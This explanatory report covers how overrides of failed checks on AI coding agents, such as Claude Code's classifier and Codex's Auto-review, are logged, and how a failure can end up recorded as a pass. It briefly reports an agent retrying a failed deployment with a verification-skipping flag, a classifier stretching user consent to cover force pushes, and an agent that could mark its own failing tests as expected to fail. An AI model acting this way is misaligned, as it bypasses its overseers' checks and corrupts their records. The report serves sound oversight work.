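# Recording human overrides of failed AI agent checks so that the failures stay visible

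## How an override can turn a recorded failure into a pass

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending emails or changing server settings. Organisations that use agents usually set up automated checks, which are tests, rules or reviewing models that pass or fail an agent's actions or outputs before they take effect. When a check fails, a person can often overrule it because they decide the action is fine, and let the action through. If the log then shows a pass, nobody can work out later how often the agent failed, or whether the people who overruled the check had good reason to.

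The most familiar check is a test suite, a set of small programs that run a piece of software and compare its behaviour with what its developers want. When an agent changes some code, a controller outside the agent runs the suite on the new version and holds that version back if a test fails. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends setting the terms before the agent starts: the command to run, the exit status it must return (a number that signals success or error), the files that must exist afterwards, and a time limit. The files matter because a test runner can return a success code even when it finds no tests.

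A policy rule is a condition that somebody has written in code. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, a manual page for the rule language Sentinel, uses the example of a rule that restricts deployments to business hours. (A deployment puts a new version of some software into service.)

A second language model can also do the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and returns a decision to block or allow. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the input so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

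### The terms, on one failed deployment

In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a deploy command failed a pre-check and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification. Suppose the agent had instead stopped after the failure and left the matter to the engineers.

The verdict is what the pre-check returned before any person acted on it, in this case a fail. A verdict can also be a pass or no result. For example, Sentinel returns "errored" when a mistake in the rule's code prevents an evaluation. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that nobody can override that status, so someone has to repair the rule.

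The disposition is what happened to the deployment after the verdict. The engineers may block it, correct it, or allow it by override. A corrected deployment needs a new verdict because the old one applies to the version that failed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording joint work by people and agents, uses "override" to mean a person's approval of an edited version, which this report calls a correction.

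An override is a person's decision to let one deployment go ahead even though it failed the pre-check, and it does not apply to later deployments. In Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers from configuration files, overriding a failed policy on one run has no effect on later runs, and the person doing it needs a special permission, according to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*.

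If the engineer instead switches the pre-check off for the evening, that is a bypass (engineers also say "inhibit"). Every deployment then goes through until somebody switches the pre-check back on, including deployments nobody had in mind when it was switched off. A standing exemption leaves the pre-check running but lets a class of future actions, such as all deployments to the test servers, past it without a new decision each time.

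A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting the requirement behind a check. For example, if company rules require a tested way to undo every deployment and one deployment has none, the head of operations may sign a waiver so that it can go ahead. Whoever signs concedes that the deployment falls short of the requirement, whereas an engineer who overrides a check may believe that the check is wrong.

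The agent's retry with the skip flag was none of these, because nobody with authority had decided anything. A log that kept only the retry would have no record of the failure.

People who use coding agents commonly use bypasses and standing exemptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off altogether.

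### Four ways a failure disappears

Laundering a failure means recording an overridden failure as a pass, or removing it from the count of failures. This usually happens without intent to deceive. Often the software has only one field for the result, so entering the approval overwrites the failure.

An override most plainly turns a failure into a pass when it overwrites the verdict. GitHub, the code-hosting site, runs automated jobs made up of steps, and a developer can mark a step so that the job continues if the step fails. According to GitHub's *Available contexts*, when such a step fails, its "outcome" field is set to failure but its "conclusion" field is set to success, so a dashboard that uses only "conclusion" shows nothing wrong. Terraform's older record format, which HashiCorp has since deprecated, keeps the failure more visible. In the sample record in HashiCorp's *Policy checks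 API reference*, the result stays "false" after the override, the count of failures stays at one, and only the status changes to "overridden". The failure and the override have separate timestamps, 31 seconds apart.

A failure can also disappear from the record when somebody reruns the check until it passes and keeps only the last result. Agents can behave differently on each attempt, and some tests fail at random, so repetition alone will often produce a pass, and more attempts make one more likely. Jarmak distinguishes between at least one of *k* attempts passing and all *k* passing, two measures that careless logging conflates. Rerunning is appropriate when the code has changed or the test machine broke down. To separate these legitimate reruns from repeated attempts to get a pass, Jarmak's rule is that a verdict never changes, and any modified version gets a new identity and must be checked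 for its own verdict.

Dropping a case from the count is harder to spot because each removal can seem reasonable. A reviewer may decide that the check was wrong and remove the case from the statistics because it "wasn't a real failure." Breakdowns of the test environment raise a milder form of the same problem. They aren't evidence against the agent, and Jarmak would not blame the agent for them, but would still count those runs, since a set that keeps losing runs no longer represents the attempts it was meant to measure.

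Finally, somebody can switch the check off, which leaves no verdict to preserve. Some software then reports a pass. On GitHub, a job skipped because of a condition reports "Success", and according to GitHub's *Status checks* it will not stop a change from merging even if the check is required. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* describes a worse case, in which one job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, those jobs report no failure, and a change that required them may be merged. CircleCI, a similar service, had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it dropped the plan so that required checks must actually run.

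### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions in a month, a check fails 60 of them, and people override 45 of those failures. The check passed 940 actions, or 94.0%, but a log that counts overrides as passes shows 985, or 98.5%. The override rate, the share of failed verdicts that people overrode, was 75% (45 of 60), and nobody can recover that figure from such a log.

| How the log treats the month | Cases counted | Failures shown | Pass rate |
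|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every verdict | 1,000 | 60 | 94.0% |
| Counts the 45 overrides as passes | 1,000 | 15 | 98.5% |
| Drops the 45 overridden cases | 955 | 15 | 98.4% |
| Check off for a random half of the actions | 500 | 30 | 94.0% |
| Same, with skipped checks counted as passes | 1,000 | 30 | 97.0% |

Rerunning the 45 until they pass also gives 98.5%. In the fourth row, the pass rate is correct even though half the failures have disappeared. Only the number of missing verdicts shows that they are gone.

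Counting overrides as passes does more harm when the agent's performance changes, because it can hide the change. Suppose the agent does worse the next month, the check fails 120 actions, and hurried reviewers override 105 of them. The check's pass rate drops to 88.0%, but the log that counts overrides as passes still shows 98.5%.

If the reviewers were right about all 45, then 98.5% is the better estimate of how the agent behaved, leaving aside any bad actions that the check missed. But in that case three quarters of the check's failures were false alarms and the check needs repair, and that problem is also not visible in the log. A person's approval is also not strong evidence by itself. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers were not overriding anything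 (no check had warned them), the code was not their own, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated reviewer. The percentage therefore can't be applied to overrides, but the result makes it hard to assume that whatever a person approved was sound.

The team that tunes the agent now has 15 failures to study instead of 60. If most of the missing 45 had one cause, the team can no longer see that pattern. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats persistent overrides as a sign of where an agent's behaviour and human judgement diverge, and the team has lost that information. A team that sees a 98.5% pass rate every month may also stop regarding failed checks as warnings, a drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance.

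An auditor is arguably worse off with an overwritten verdict than with a missing one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a rule required a grant of permission for an email that an agent handled. The operator had lost the mail server's log in a storage migration, and no surviving record contained the grant. The auditor therefore answers "undecidable" and reports the lost log as a separate finding, whereas a false "pass" would have raised no question. Signing the log does not help much, because a signature can reveal that somebody altered an entry later but cannot correct an entry that was wrong from the start or supply one that was missing. In another of the paper's examples, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four.

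Recording overrides as passes also causes problems for people who train models on the records, because past decisions are often used as labels. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, including some from sessions where an employee had denied the action. If someone had approved those actions and the log had shown a pass, they could have entered the data as examples of good conduct. In the thousand-action month, 45 actions that failed the check would carry the same label as the 940 that passed it. A developer who trains the agent on those labels rewards it for repeating all 45, whether or not they were sound. The check's verdict can also be wrong, so a usable record needs separate fields for verdict and disposition.

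### Why organisations cannot simply forbid overrides

When real danger is rare, most failed checks may be false alarms. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of the company's own traffic and missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If 100 were dangerous, about a third of the blocks would be mistakes. The miss rate comes from very few cases, but a different rate would hardly change the conclusion.

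Test suites can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a well-known set of coding problems. The auditors examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because they chose problems with a high failure rate, the 59.4% figure does not describe tests in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI later reviewed another popular coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, and judged roughly 30% of its tasks broken, some because they were too strict.

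Some engineers nevertheless want checks that nobody can bypass. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, proposes a "verification wall", a gate between an agent's proposed action and its execution. If an action fails this check, the system does not run it and refers it to a person with the evidence. Under the survey's conditions, a run is sound only if the gate allowed every executed action, so, read literally, an override would be a breach. The survey presents the scheme as a design template that nobody has yet tested as a whole, and accepts that a gate guarantees only the properties it models and can itself be defective. The wall is a sensible limit on the agent, but the scheme leaves open what a person should do when the gate is wrong.

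When people cannot override a check, in practice they remove it or go around it. HashiCorp's strictest setting for a policy rule, "hard mandatory", allows no override, and according to the company's manual, the only way past such a rule is to delete it. HashiCorp's newer form of policy evaluation merges the strict setting and the softer one into a single level that authorised people can override. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance on agents that requiring human sign-off for every change, whatever the risk, creates bottlenecks that "incentivize bypass". Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because constant prompts were pushing engineers to switch permission checks off entirely. These are practitioners' observations, one of them from a vendor's success story, and none measures how often a strict check leads people to remove or bypass it.

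A ban on overrides can still be right where a single mistake can't be undone. Claude Code's reviewing model is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who is sure the transfer is legitimate has to run the command by hand or leave auto mode, and leaving auto mode also turns off the reviewer for all later commands until the user switches back.

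## Overriding a denied action in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code both have a reviewing model that can deny an action. In both, the user can override the denial for that one action, and the model keeps reviewing the others. After the user approves the action, the agent has to try it again, and the reviewing model can still deny it.

### A denial in Codex

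Codex keeps its agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but must ask before doing anything outside it, such as editing a file in another folder or opening an unfamiliar website. Normally a person answers, but if the user turns on Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers instead.

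According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's manual page, a denial and an override go like this:

1. The reviewer denies the request and gives a reason. Codex passes the reason to the main agent, with an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.
2. The user types `/approve`, which opens a list of recent denials, and picks one action. Codex keeps up to 10 recent denials for each conversation thread.
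3. Codex adds a marker showing that the user has approved this exact action. The approval covers one retry in the same context and does not extend to similar actions later.
4. The agent retries, and the reviewer examines the request again, this time with the user's approval in view. It can deny the action again if its policy puts that kind of denial beyond the user's power to overrule.

After a successful override, the same action has two verdicts, a fail and then a pass. The reviewer was given the user's approval before it issued the pass, so the two verdicts aren't independent. In a log that kept only the latest verdict, the override would look like an ordinary approval by the reviewer.

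OpenAI says these steps describe the current open-source version, and its engineers are still changing the reviewer. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a change, from the late 2026 release notes, to how Codex reuses the reviewer's history.

Users rarely reach step 2. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent did 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. These ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings, according to the post. OpenAI monitors user overrides, but the post gives no override rate, so outsiders can't tell whether users overrule most denials or almost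 none.

Codex also interrupts an agent after three denials in a row within one turn (the agent's work on a single user message), or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The second limit catches an agent that mixes risky requests with harmless ones, since any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Codex reports timed-out reviews separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

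### A block in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode first applies any permission rules that the user or the company has written. It then lets the agent read files and edit most of the project folder without review, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's manual, the many actions the classifier blocks by default include production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite the shared history of a code repository), and attempts to switch off the automated checks on a code change.

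Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or company policy prevents it.

When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and looks for another way to proceed. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recently blocked ones. Claude Code then sends the agent a message that it may retry. Since every action goes through the same decision order, the retry presumably goes back to the classifier, as it does in Codex.

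The user can also give permission in the conversation. The message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

According to Anthropic's release notes, since October 30, 2026, Claude Code has refused approvals from the list of blocked actions when the user can't read the whole command, even if only because the terminal window is too short. This is an improvement because users can't judge the part of a command they haven't seen.

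If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Both limits are fixed. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Where Codex stops the agent, Claude Code leaves the decision to the user, who may approve out of habit.

In an unattended run, such as one a script starts overnight, nobody is available to ask. Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode described a program that terminated such a run at the limit. According to the current manual, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. It can therefore keep making new attempts, and each one brings another chance that the classifier will allow an action it should block.

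### Rules that a user can outweigh

Anthropic's configuration guide sorts the classifier's rules into tiers. A "hard deny", such as the built-in rule against sending data to outside parties, blocks an action whatever the user says. A "soft deny" blocks an action unless a written exception, which Anthropic calls an "allow" entry, covers it or a user message specifically describes it. A request to "clean up the repo" is too general to lift the block.

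Companies and developers can both add entries to these lists, in ordinary English. A developer can't remove the company's entries but can add exceptions that override some of them. Suppose a company adds a soft rule against deleting anything on its staging servers, and a developer adds an exception for old test databases there. The exception takes precedence, so the deletion goes through. According to Anthropic's guide, this arrangement is "not a hard policy boundary". The classifier presumably returns an ordinary approval then, so the record would contain no failure to review.

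Whoever writes the settings can weaken even a hard deny. A custom list of hard rules replaces the built-in list unless it includes a placeholder for the defaults. A developer who leaves out the placeholder therefore drops the rule against sending data out, unless the company's settings supply it.

For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate kind of deny rule in company-managed settings. Claude Code applies this rule before the action reaches the classifier, and according to the guide, nothing can override it. The manual describes two limits. A "mod", an add-on that changes how Claude Code behaves, can approve some calls that match a deny rule, though it is unclear whether these include calls that match a company's own rules. Deny rules also match the text of a command, so in some configurations the agent can avoid a match by writing the command differently. A hard deny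 depends less on the command's wording, but it requires a model to recognise the danger.

Codex has a similar division of power. A company can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and its version takes precedence over a developer's.

### Standing exemptions

After a one-time override, the check can still fail a later force push, and the record will then show both failures. If a standing exemption applies before the classifier runs, the classifier never evaluates the later actions that the exemption covers.

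In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had such an exemption in the form of an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule has a very broad one; in the second, about a quarter of active users have a very broad rule.

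Other users turned off the prompts instead of using the rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode without prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user's rule always let Codex start another copy of itself with its protections off.

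Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules until the user leaves it. Narrower rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force, and the commands they cover normally bypass the classifier. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't think of, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay. OpenAI advises writing rules for precise commands and, if too many routine actions need review, adjusting the sandbox's boundary rather than training the reviewer to approve them.

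### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic (its earlier engineering post gave 93%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show that, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom presumably doesn't explain that rate. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, although some may do so simply because they want the work done differently.

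An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused a dangerous command. Anthropic recruited them through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

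The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, against the testers' 143. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them (about 5%). On these figures, human review of commands the classifier had already allowed would have added very little.

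Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after a while, which hospitals call alert fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, so this decline is weaker evidence than the overall figure.

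The task was artificial, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete their own database. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The classifier's 89% is probably too high, since the commands were plainly dangerous and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but only very serious problems could account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

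Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only loosely, because a model did the grading and people who approve actions by hand may be doing different work from people who use auto mode.

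A person who overrides a block may well pay more attention than the testers did, since they have to open the list of blocked actions and find the command before approving it. The results probably apply better to Claude Code's fallback after repeated blocks, when the user gets an ordinary prompt mid-task and can clear it by saying yes.

### When the classifier stretches an approval

Even a careful one-time approval can have a wider effect than the user intended. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it treated an instruction to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it applied the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording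 the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An override can therefore become a standing exemption that nobody wrote down. For example, a user allows one force push, and an hour later the classifier treats that approval as consent for a force push to a different branch. The log shows the second action as passed, so a reader would have no reason to review it.

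The finding probably rests on few cases, since 17% of 52 is nine misses. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default. Under the rule in the current manual, an approval covers only the action the user named, but the manual has no new measurement of how often the classifier follows this rule.

If a user tells Claude Code not to push any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that has to hold.

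Codex has the better design here because its marker ties the approval to one exact action and one retry, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess how far the user's permission goes. But the reviewer also accepts ordinary user messages as authorisation for some risky actions, so it could make the same mistake there. It correctly denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases of overreach in OpenAI's tests, but Trębacz and colleagues don't break down the rest by cause.

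### What remains in the logs

Both products keep transcripts on the user's computer. They can also send logs to a server the company chooses, using a common format called OpenTelemetry, if the company sets up this export.

The events that Codex exports include user prompts, approval decisions, command results, and the network filter's decisions to allow or deny a connection (OpenAI, 2026). *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a third-party guide, adds that every event carries identifiers for the session and the user's account. When a security alert concerns Codex, an AI system at OpenAI reviews these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Customers on Enterprise and Edu plans can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform.

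Codex keeps the transcripts of review sessions by default, so the first denial and its reason should still be on the user's machine after the retry succeeds. The `/approve` list can't replace these transcripts because it holds only 10 recent denials. Neither OpenAI's manual page nor its account of its own practice describes a field that links the retry to the denial.

Claude Code's export keeps the first denial too. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, every call that the agent makes has a unique identifier and produces a decision record, marked "accept" or "reject". Only calls that run also produce a result record. Suppose the classifier blocks a force push at 10:02 and passes it at 10:05, after the user has approved a retry. With the newest fields, the log would look roughly like this:

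| Time | Record | Decision | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Decision on call A | reject | block |
| 10:05 | Decision on call B | accept | allow |
| 10:05 | Result of call B | accept | (no such field) |

The denial remains on record, but no field in the decision record links call B to call A or shows that the second verdict followed a person's approval. An analyst would have to match the calls by session, time and command, and the export omits command text by default. A count based only on the result records will miss every denial. The fallback prompt leaves a clearer trace because the decision record then lists the user's one-time approval as the source of the decision.

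The field for the classifier's verdict is new. In the autumn, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code still listed a single source, "config", for automatic decisions, whether they came from allow rules, company policy or the permission mode. By November, the page for Cowork, another Anthropic agent, listed a separate verdict field with four values: allow, block, no verdict, and unavailable. It refers readers to the Claude Code documentation for their meaning. This is close to recording verdict and disposition separately, although a check that breaks down partway through can still appear as a block.

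If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it out of the user's list of recently blocked actions. A company can catch these denials with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a set event. According to Anthropic's reference page, one such hook runs on every auto mode denial, with or without a verdict. The same hook can tell the agent that it may retry an action that the classifier denied. Because no person is involved in allowing these retries, a company would need to record them separately from human overrides.

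Administrators can lock the destination of Claude Code's logs so that developers can't redirect them. A developer can still turn off the export unless administrators lock that setting too. The local transcripts are a weaker source for audits because their format changes between versions, though the classifier blocks the agent from writing to them.

Claude Code also records changes of permission mode during a session, with the old and new modes, so a user who turns the checks off partway through leaves a trace. A session that starts with the checks off involves no change, so an auditor who relied on these records would miss that session.

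## How software tools record a failed check that someone let through

Software tools handled overridden checks before coding agents came into use. GitHub's block on leaked passwords, the SARIF format for analysis results and the test tool pytest all keep a record of the original failure, as does a newer Palo Alto Networks product for testing AI agents. But many programs leave overridden failures out of their usual totals.

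### Leaked passwords on GitHub

GitHub's push protection scans code when a developer uploads it (a "push") and blocks the upload if it finds a secret such as a password or an access key. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, by default anyone who can write to the repository can get past the block by giving a reason. GitHub calls this a bypass, but it is an override, because the check stays on for other pushes. The developer then has three hours to push again before having to repeat the process.

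A developer who overrides GitHub's block on a secret picks one of three reasons. For "I'll fix it later", GitHub opens an alert in the repository's Security tab. For "It's a false positive" and "It's used in tests", it creates an alert that is already closed, with the reason as its resolution. It also adds every override to the audit log, so the failure stays readable. A team can count overrides with the `is_bypassed` filter, which returns only alerts that came from an override. Calculating the override rate also requires a separate count of blocks, because a developer who removes the secret after a block creates no such alert.

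The weak point is that the person who overrides the block also decides whether the alert starts out open or closed. If a developer in a hurry marks a real key as a false positive, a team working through its open alerts will never see it. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether anyone is notified. One page describes an email sent after any override to owners and administrators who watch the repository, with a link to the secret and the reason. The instructions for the web interface describe no notification when the reason is a false positive or a test. It would be safer for the team to filter for closed alerts and check a sample.

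One override can also let the same secret through in later pushes, including in other files. GitHub doesn't block a secret again if the repository already has an alert for it, and GitHub's wording makes no exception for closed alerts.

GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* describes how organisations can choose which people and teams may override a block. Other contributors must send a request, which expires after seven days. According to GitHub's *Push protection bypass request details are included in the REST API* (2024), the reviewer, the comment and a link to the request then appear with the alert. Codex and Claude Code have no documented field that links a successful retry to the earlier denial in this way. Reviewers can also retrieve the requests directly through the API, according to GitHub's *Manage push protection bypass requests for secret scanning with the REST API* (2025),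 so an auditor need not start from the alerts.

Organisation owners and security managers can always override without asking for approval. An organisation can also exempt chosen accounts from push protection, which GitHub recommends for trusted automation such as migration bots. If an organisation exempted a coding agent's account, GitHub would record no failures for that agent.

Some security teams watch the audit log for overrides. *Github Push Protection Bypass Detected* (Faisal, 2024) provides a rule that raises an alert when the log shows that someone has bypassed GitHub's push protection. The rule works only if the organisation streams its audit log, and it rates the event as low severity.

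GitHub's code scanning, which looks for vulnerabilities, has a similar system for dismissing alerts. *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (GitHub, 2026) announced a new dismissal reason for vulnerabilities that remain in the code while something outside it, such as a firewall that filters web traffic, reduces the risk. This separates them from alerts marked "Won't fix", which is useful because somebody has to keep the firewall running for as long as the vulnerability remains.

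Organisations can also require a second person to approve dismissals. According to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning now available* (2025), each request needs a comment, and the alert stays open if the approver refuses. Turning the feature on doesn't reopen alerts that were already dismissed, so an auditor may find dismissals with and without a second approval in the same list.

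### Suppressed findings in SARIF

Static analysis tools look for faults in code without running it. Many can write their results in SARIF, a file format from the standards body OASIS. A developer who decides that a finding doesn't need fixing can suppress it, often with a comment next to the code. SARIF keeps the finding in the file and attaches the suppression to it, with separate fields for the tool's verdict and the developer's decision.

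According to OASIS, a suppression must state its kind, which is "inSource" for a marker in the code and "external" for a decision in a separate store, such as a database. The optional justification and status fields are more useful to an auditor. The justification explains the decision in free text, and the status can be "accepted", "underReview" or "rejected". The format has no standard field for who approved the suppression, when they approved it or when it expires. The repository's history will usually supply the author and date of a comment in the code, but an external store has to record them itself.

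In SARIF, an empty list of suppressions means that nobody suppressed the finding. If the list is absent, that information is missing, and a program must treat the finding as not suppressed. This is a good default because a gap in the record can't hide a failure.

OASIS designed these fields partly for audits, in which a team has to show that it looked at every required result and either fixed it or explicitly decided not to. But according to the standard, development tools typically leave suppressed results out of build logs, error lists and bug counts. A manager who only sees the bug count will therefore miss a failure that an auditor can find by opening the file.

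Programs also differ in how they treat a suppressed finding. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, its analysis tool CodeQL keeps the result and attaches a suppression to it. But in *upload-sarif@v2 Doesn't support suppressions property in Sarif files*, a user, tdonaworth (2022), reported that GitHub's code scanning ignored suppressions in uploaded files and showed the findings as live. For GitLab, another code-hosting site, Bhat proposed in *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact* that a suppressed finding be left out of the report unless its status is "underReview" or "rejected".

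Suppose a file contains 60 findings and developers have suppressed 45 of them, all with the status "accepted". The behaviour that tdonaworth described would show 60 live findings, and Bhat's change would show 15. A reader couldn't tell from either total that people had overridden 45 failures, although the file contains the information needed to count them.

Tools may also leave the optional fields empty. In tdonaworth's example from the analysis tool Semgrep, the suppression contains only its kind, with no status or justification.

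A suppression comment usually exempts one finding on all later runs, because it stays in the code. The check still runs, unlike with an allow rule in Claude Code, but nothing in the format prompts anyone to reconsider the decision.

### Tests that developers expect to fail

pytest, a test tool for the programming language Python, can prompt that second look. A developer can mark a test "xfail" if they expect it to fail, for instance because nobody has fixed a known bug. According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*, the test normally still runs. If it fails, pytest reports it as XFAIL, and if it passes, as XPASS ("unexpectedly passing"). By default neither result makes the whole suite fail.

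Developers can also skip a test, but then pytest doesn't run it and there is no verdict. Ganssle (2021), in *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, finds that people often confuse skip with xfail and gives a good reason to prefer xfail for known bugs. If an unrelated change fixes the bug, the unexpected pass reveals the fix, and the developer then has a test that will catch the bug if it returns.

An unexpected pass is easy to overlook when the suite still succeeds, so pytest has a strict setting that turns it into a failure. Suppose a team tests whether its agent asks before deleting a code branch. The agent doesn't ask, but the team marks the test xfail (expected to fail) and releases the agent anyway. Later, a new model does ask. In strict mode, the suite fails until somebody removes the mark or changes the setting. Once the mark is gone, the test fails as usual if a later model stops asking.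 Without strict mode, the mark may stay for months, and the suite would still succeed if a later model stopped asking.

Strict mode forces a review when the original reason for an exemption may no longer apply, which an expiry date can't do. It suits faults that occur every time. An agent that asks before acting on four attempts out of five would keep triggering a review, so the team would need a test that covers many attempts and passes only if the agent succeeds above a set rate.

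The developer can also specify the expected kind of error in the mark, and pytest then reports any other error as a regular failure. Without this detail, a mark for a minor known bug could hide a serious new one in the same test.

pytest's records have gaps too. A developer can tell it not to run an xfail test at all, which makes sense if the test crashes the whole program, but pytest still counts the test as xfailed. The sample output in the documentation ends with "7 xfailed", although one of those seven tests never ran. A reason is optional in most cases, and pytest hides the details unless the user asks for them.

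An auditor can recover much of this by running pytest with `--runxfail`, which runs and reports the marked tests as if nobody had marked them. This gives results for the current version but can't recover earlier ones. Anyone who can edit the test file can add a mark, and the mark has no field for an approver. Even a coding agent could mark its own failing test as expected to fail, without a person deciding to allow it. A team that lets agents edit tests should have a person review every new mark.

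### Edited verdicts in a red-teaming tool

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a tool for red teaming AI models and agents, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. The tool sends a series of attacks and uses language models, called judge models, to grade the responses and identify which attacks succeeded. From these results it calculates an attack success rate and a risk score from 0 to 100, which depends on how many attacks succeeded and how severe they were.

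The judge can be wrong, so a person can change its verdicts. Palo Alto Networks' *Override Attack Success Status* describes how a reviewer opens an attack, reads the judge's reasoning, and marks a response as safe or compromised. The reviewer can also use buttons to mark all responses safe, mark them all compromised, or revert every change. After saving, the reviewer tells the tool to recalculate the score and the rest of the report. This changes a test result rather than letting an action through, but it affects the failure count in the same way as recording overrides as passes in a log.

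Palo Alto Networks' AI red teaming tool keeps the original verdict when a reviewer corrects it. According to *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the original is "always preserved" and the reviewer can restore it. The exported report includes both verdicts, the reviewer's identity and the time of each correction. The page with the steps is vaguer, describing an audit trail with the judge's verdict "or updated verdict", but the description of the export makes clear that both are kept. Neither page mentions a field for the reviewer's reason.

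It is less clear whether the tool keeps the first score. The company describes recalculating the score and updating the report, but doesn't mention storing the earlier one. An auditor could work out the original success rate from the original verdicts. The original risk score would be harder to recover because the documentation lists its inputs but gives no formula, so the auditor would probably have to revert the changes in the tool and recalculate. A simple precaution is to export the report before anyone edits it.

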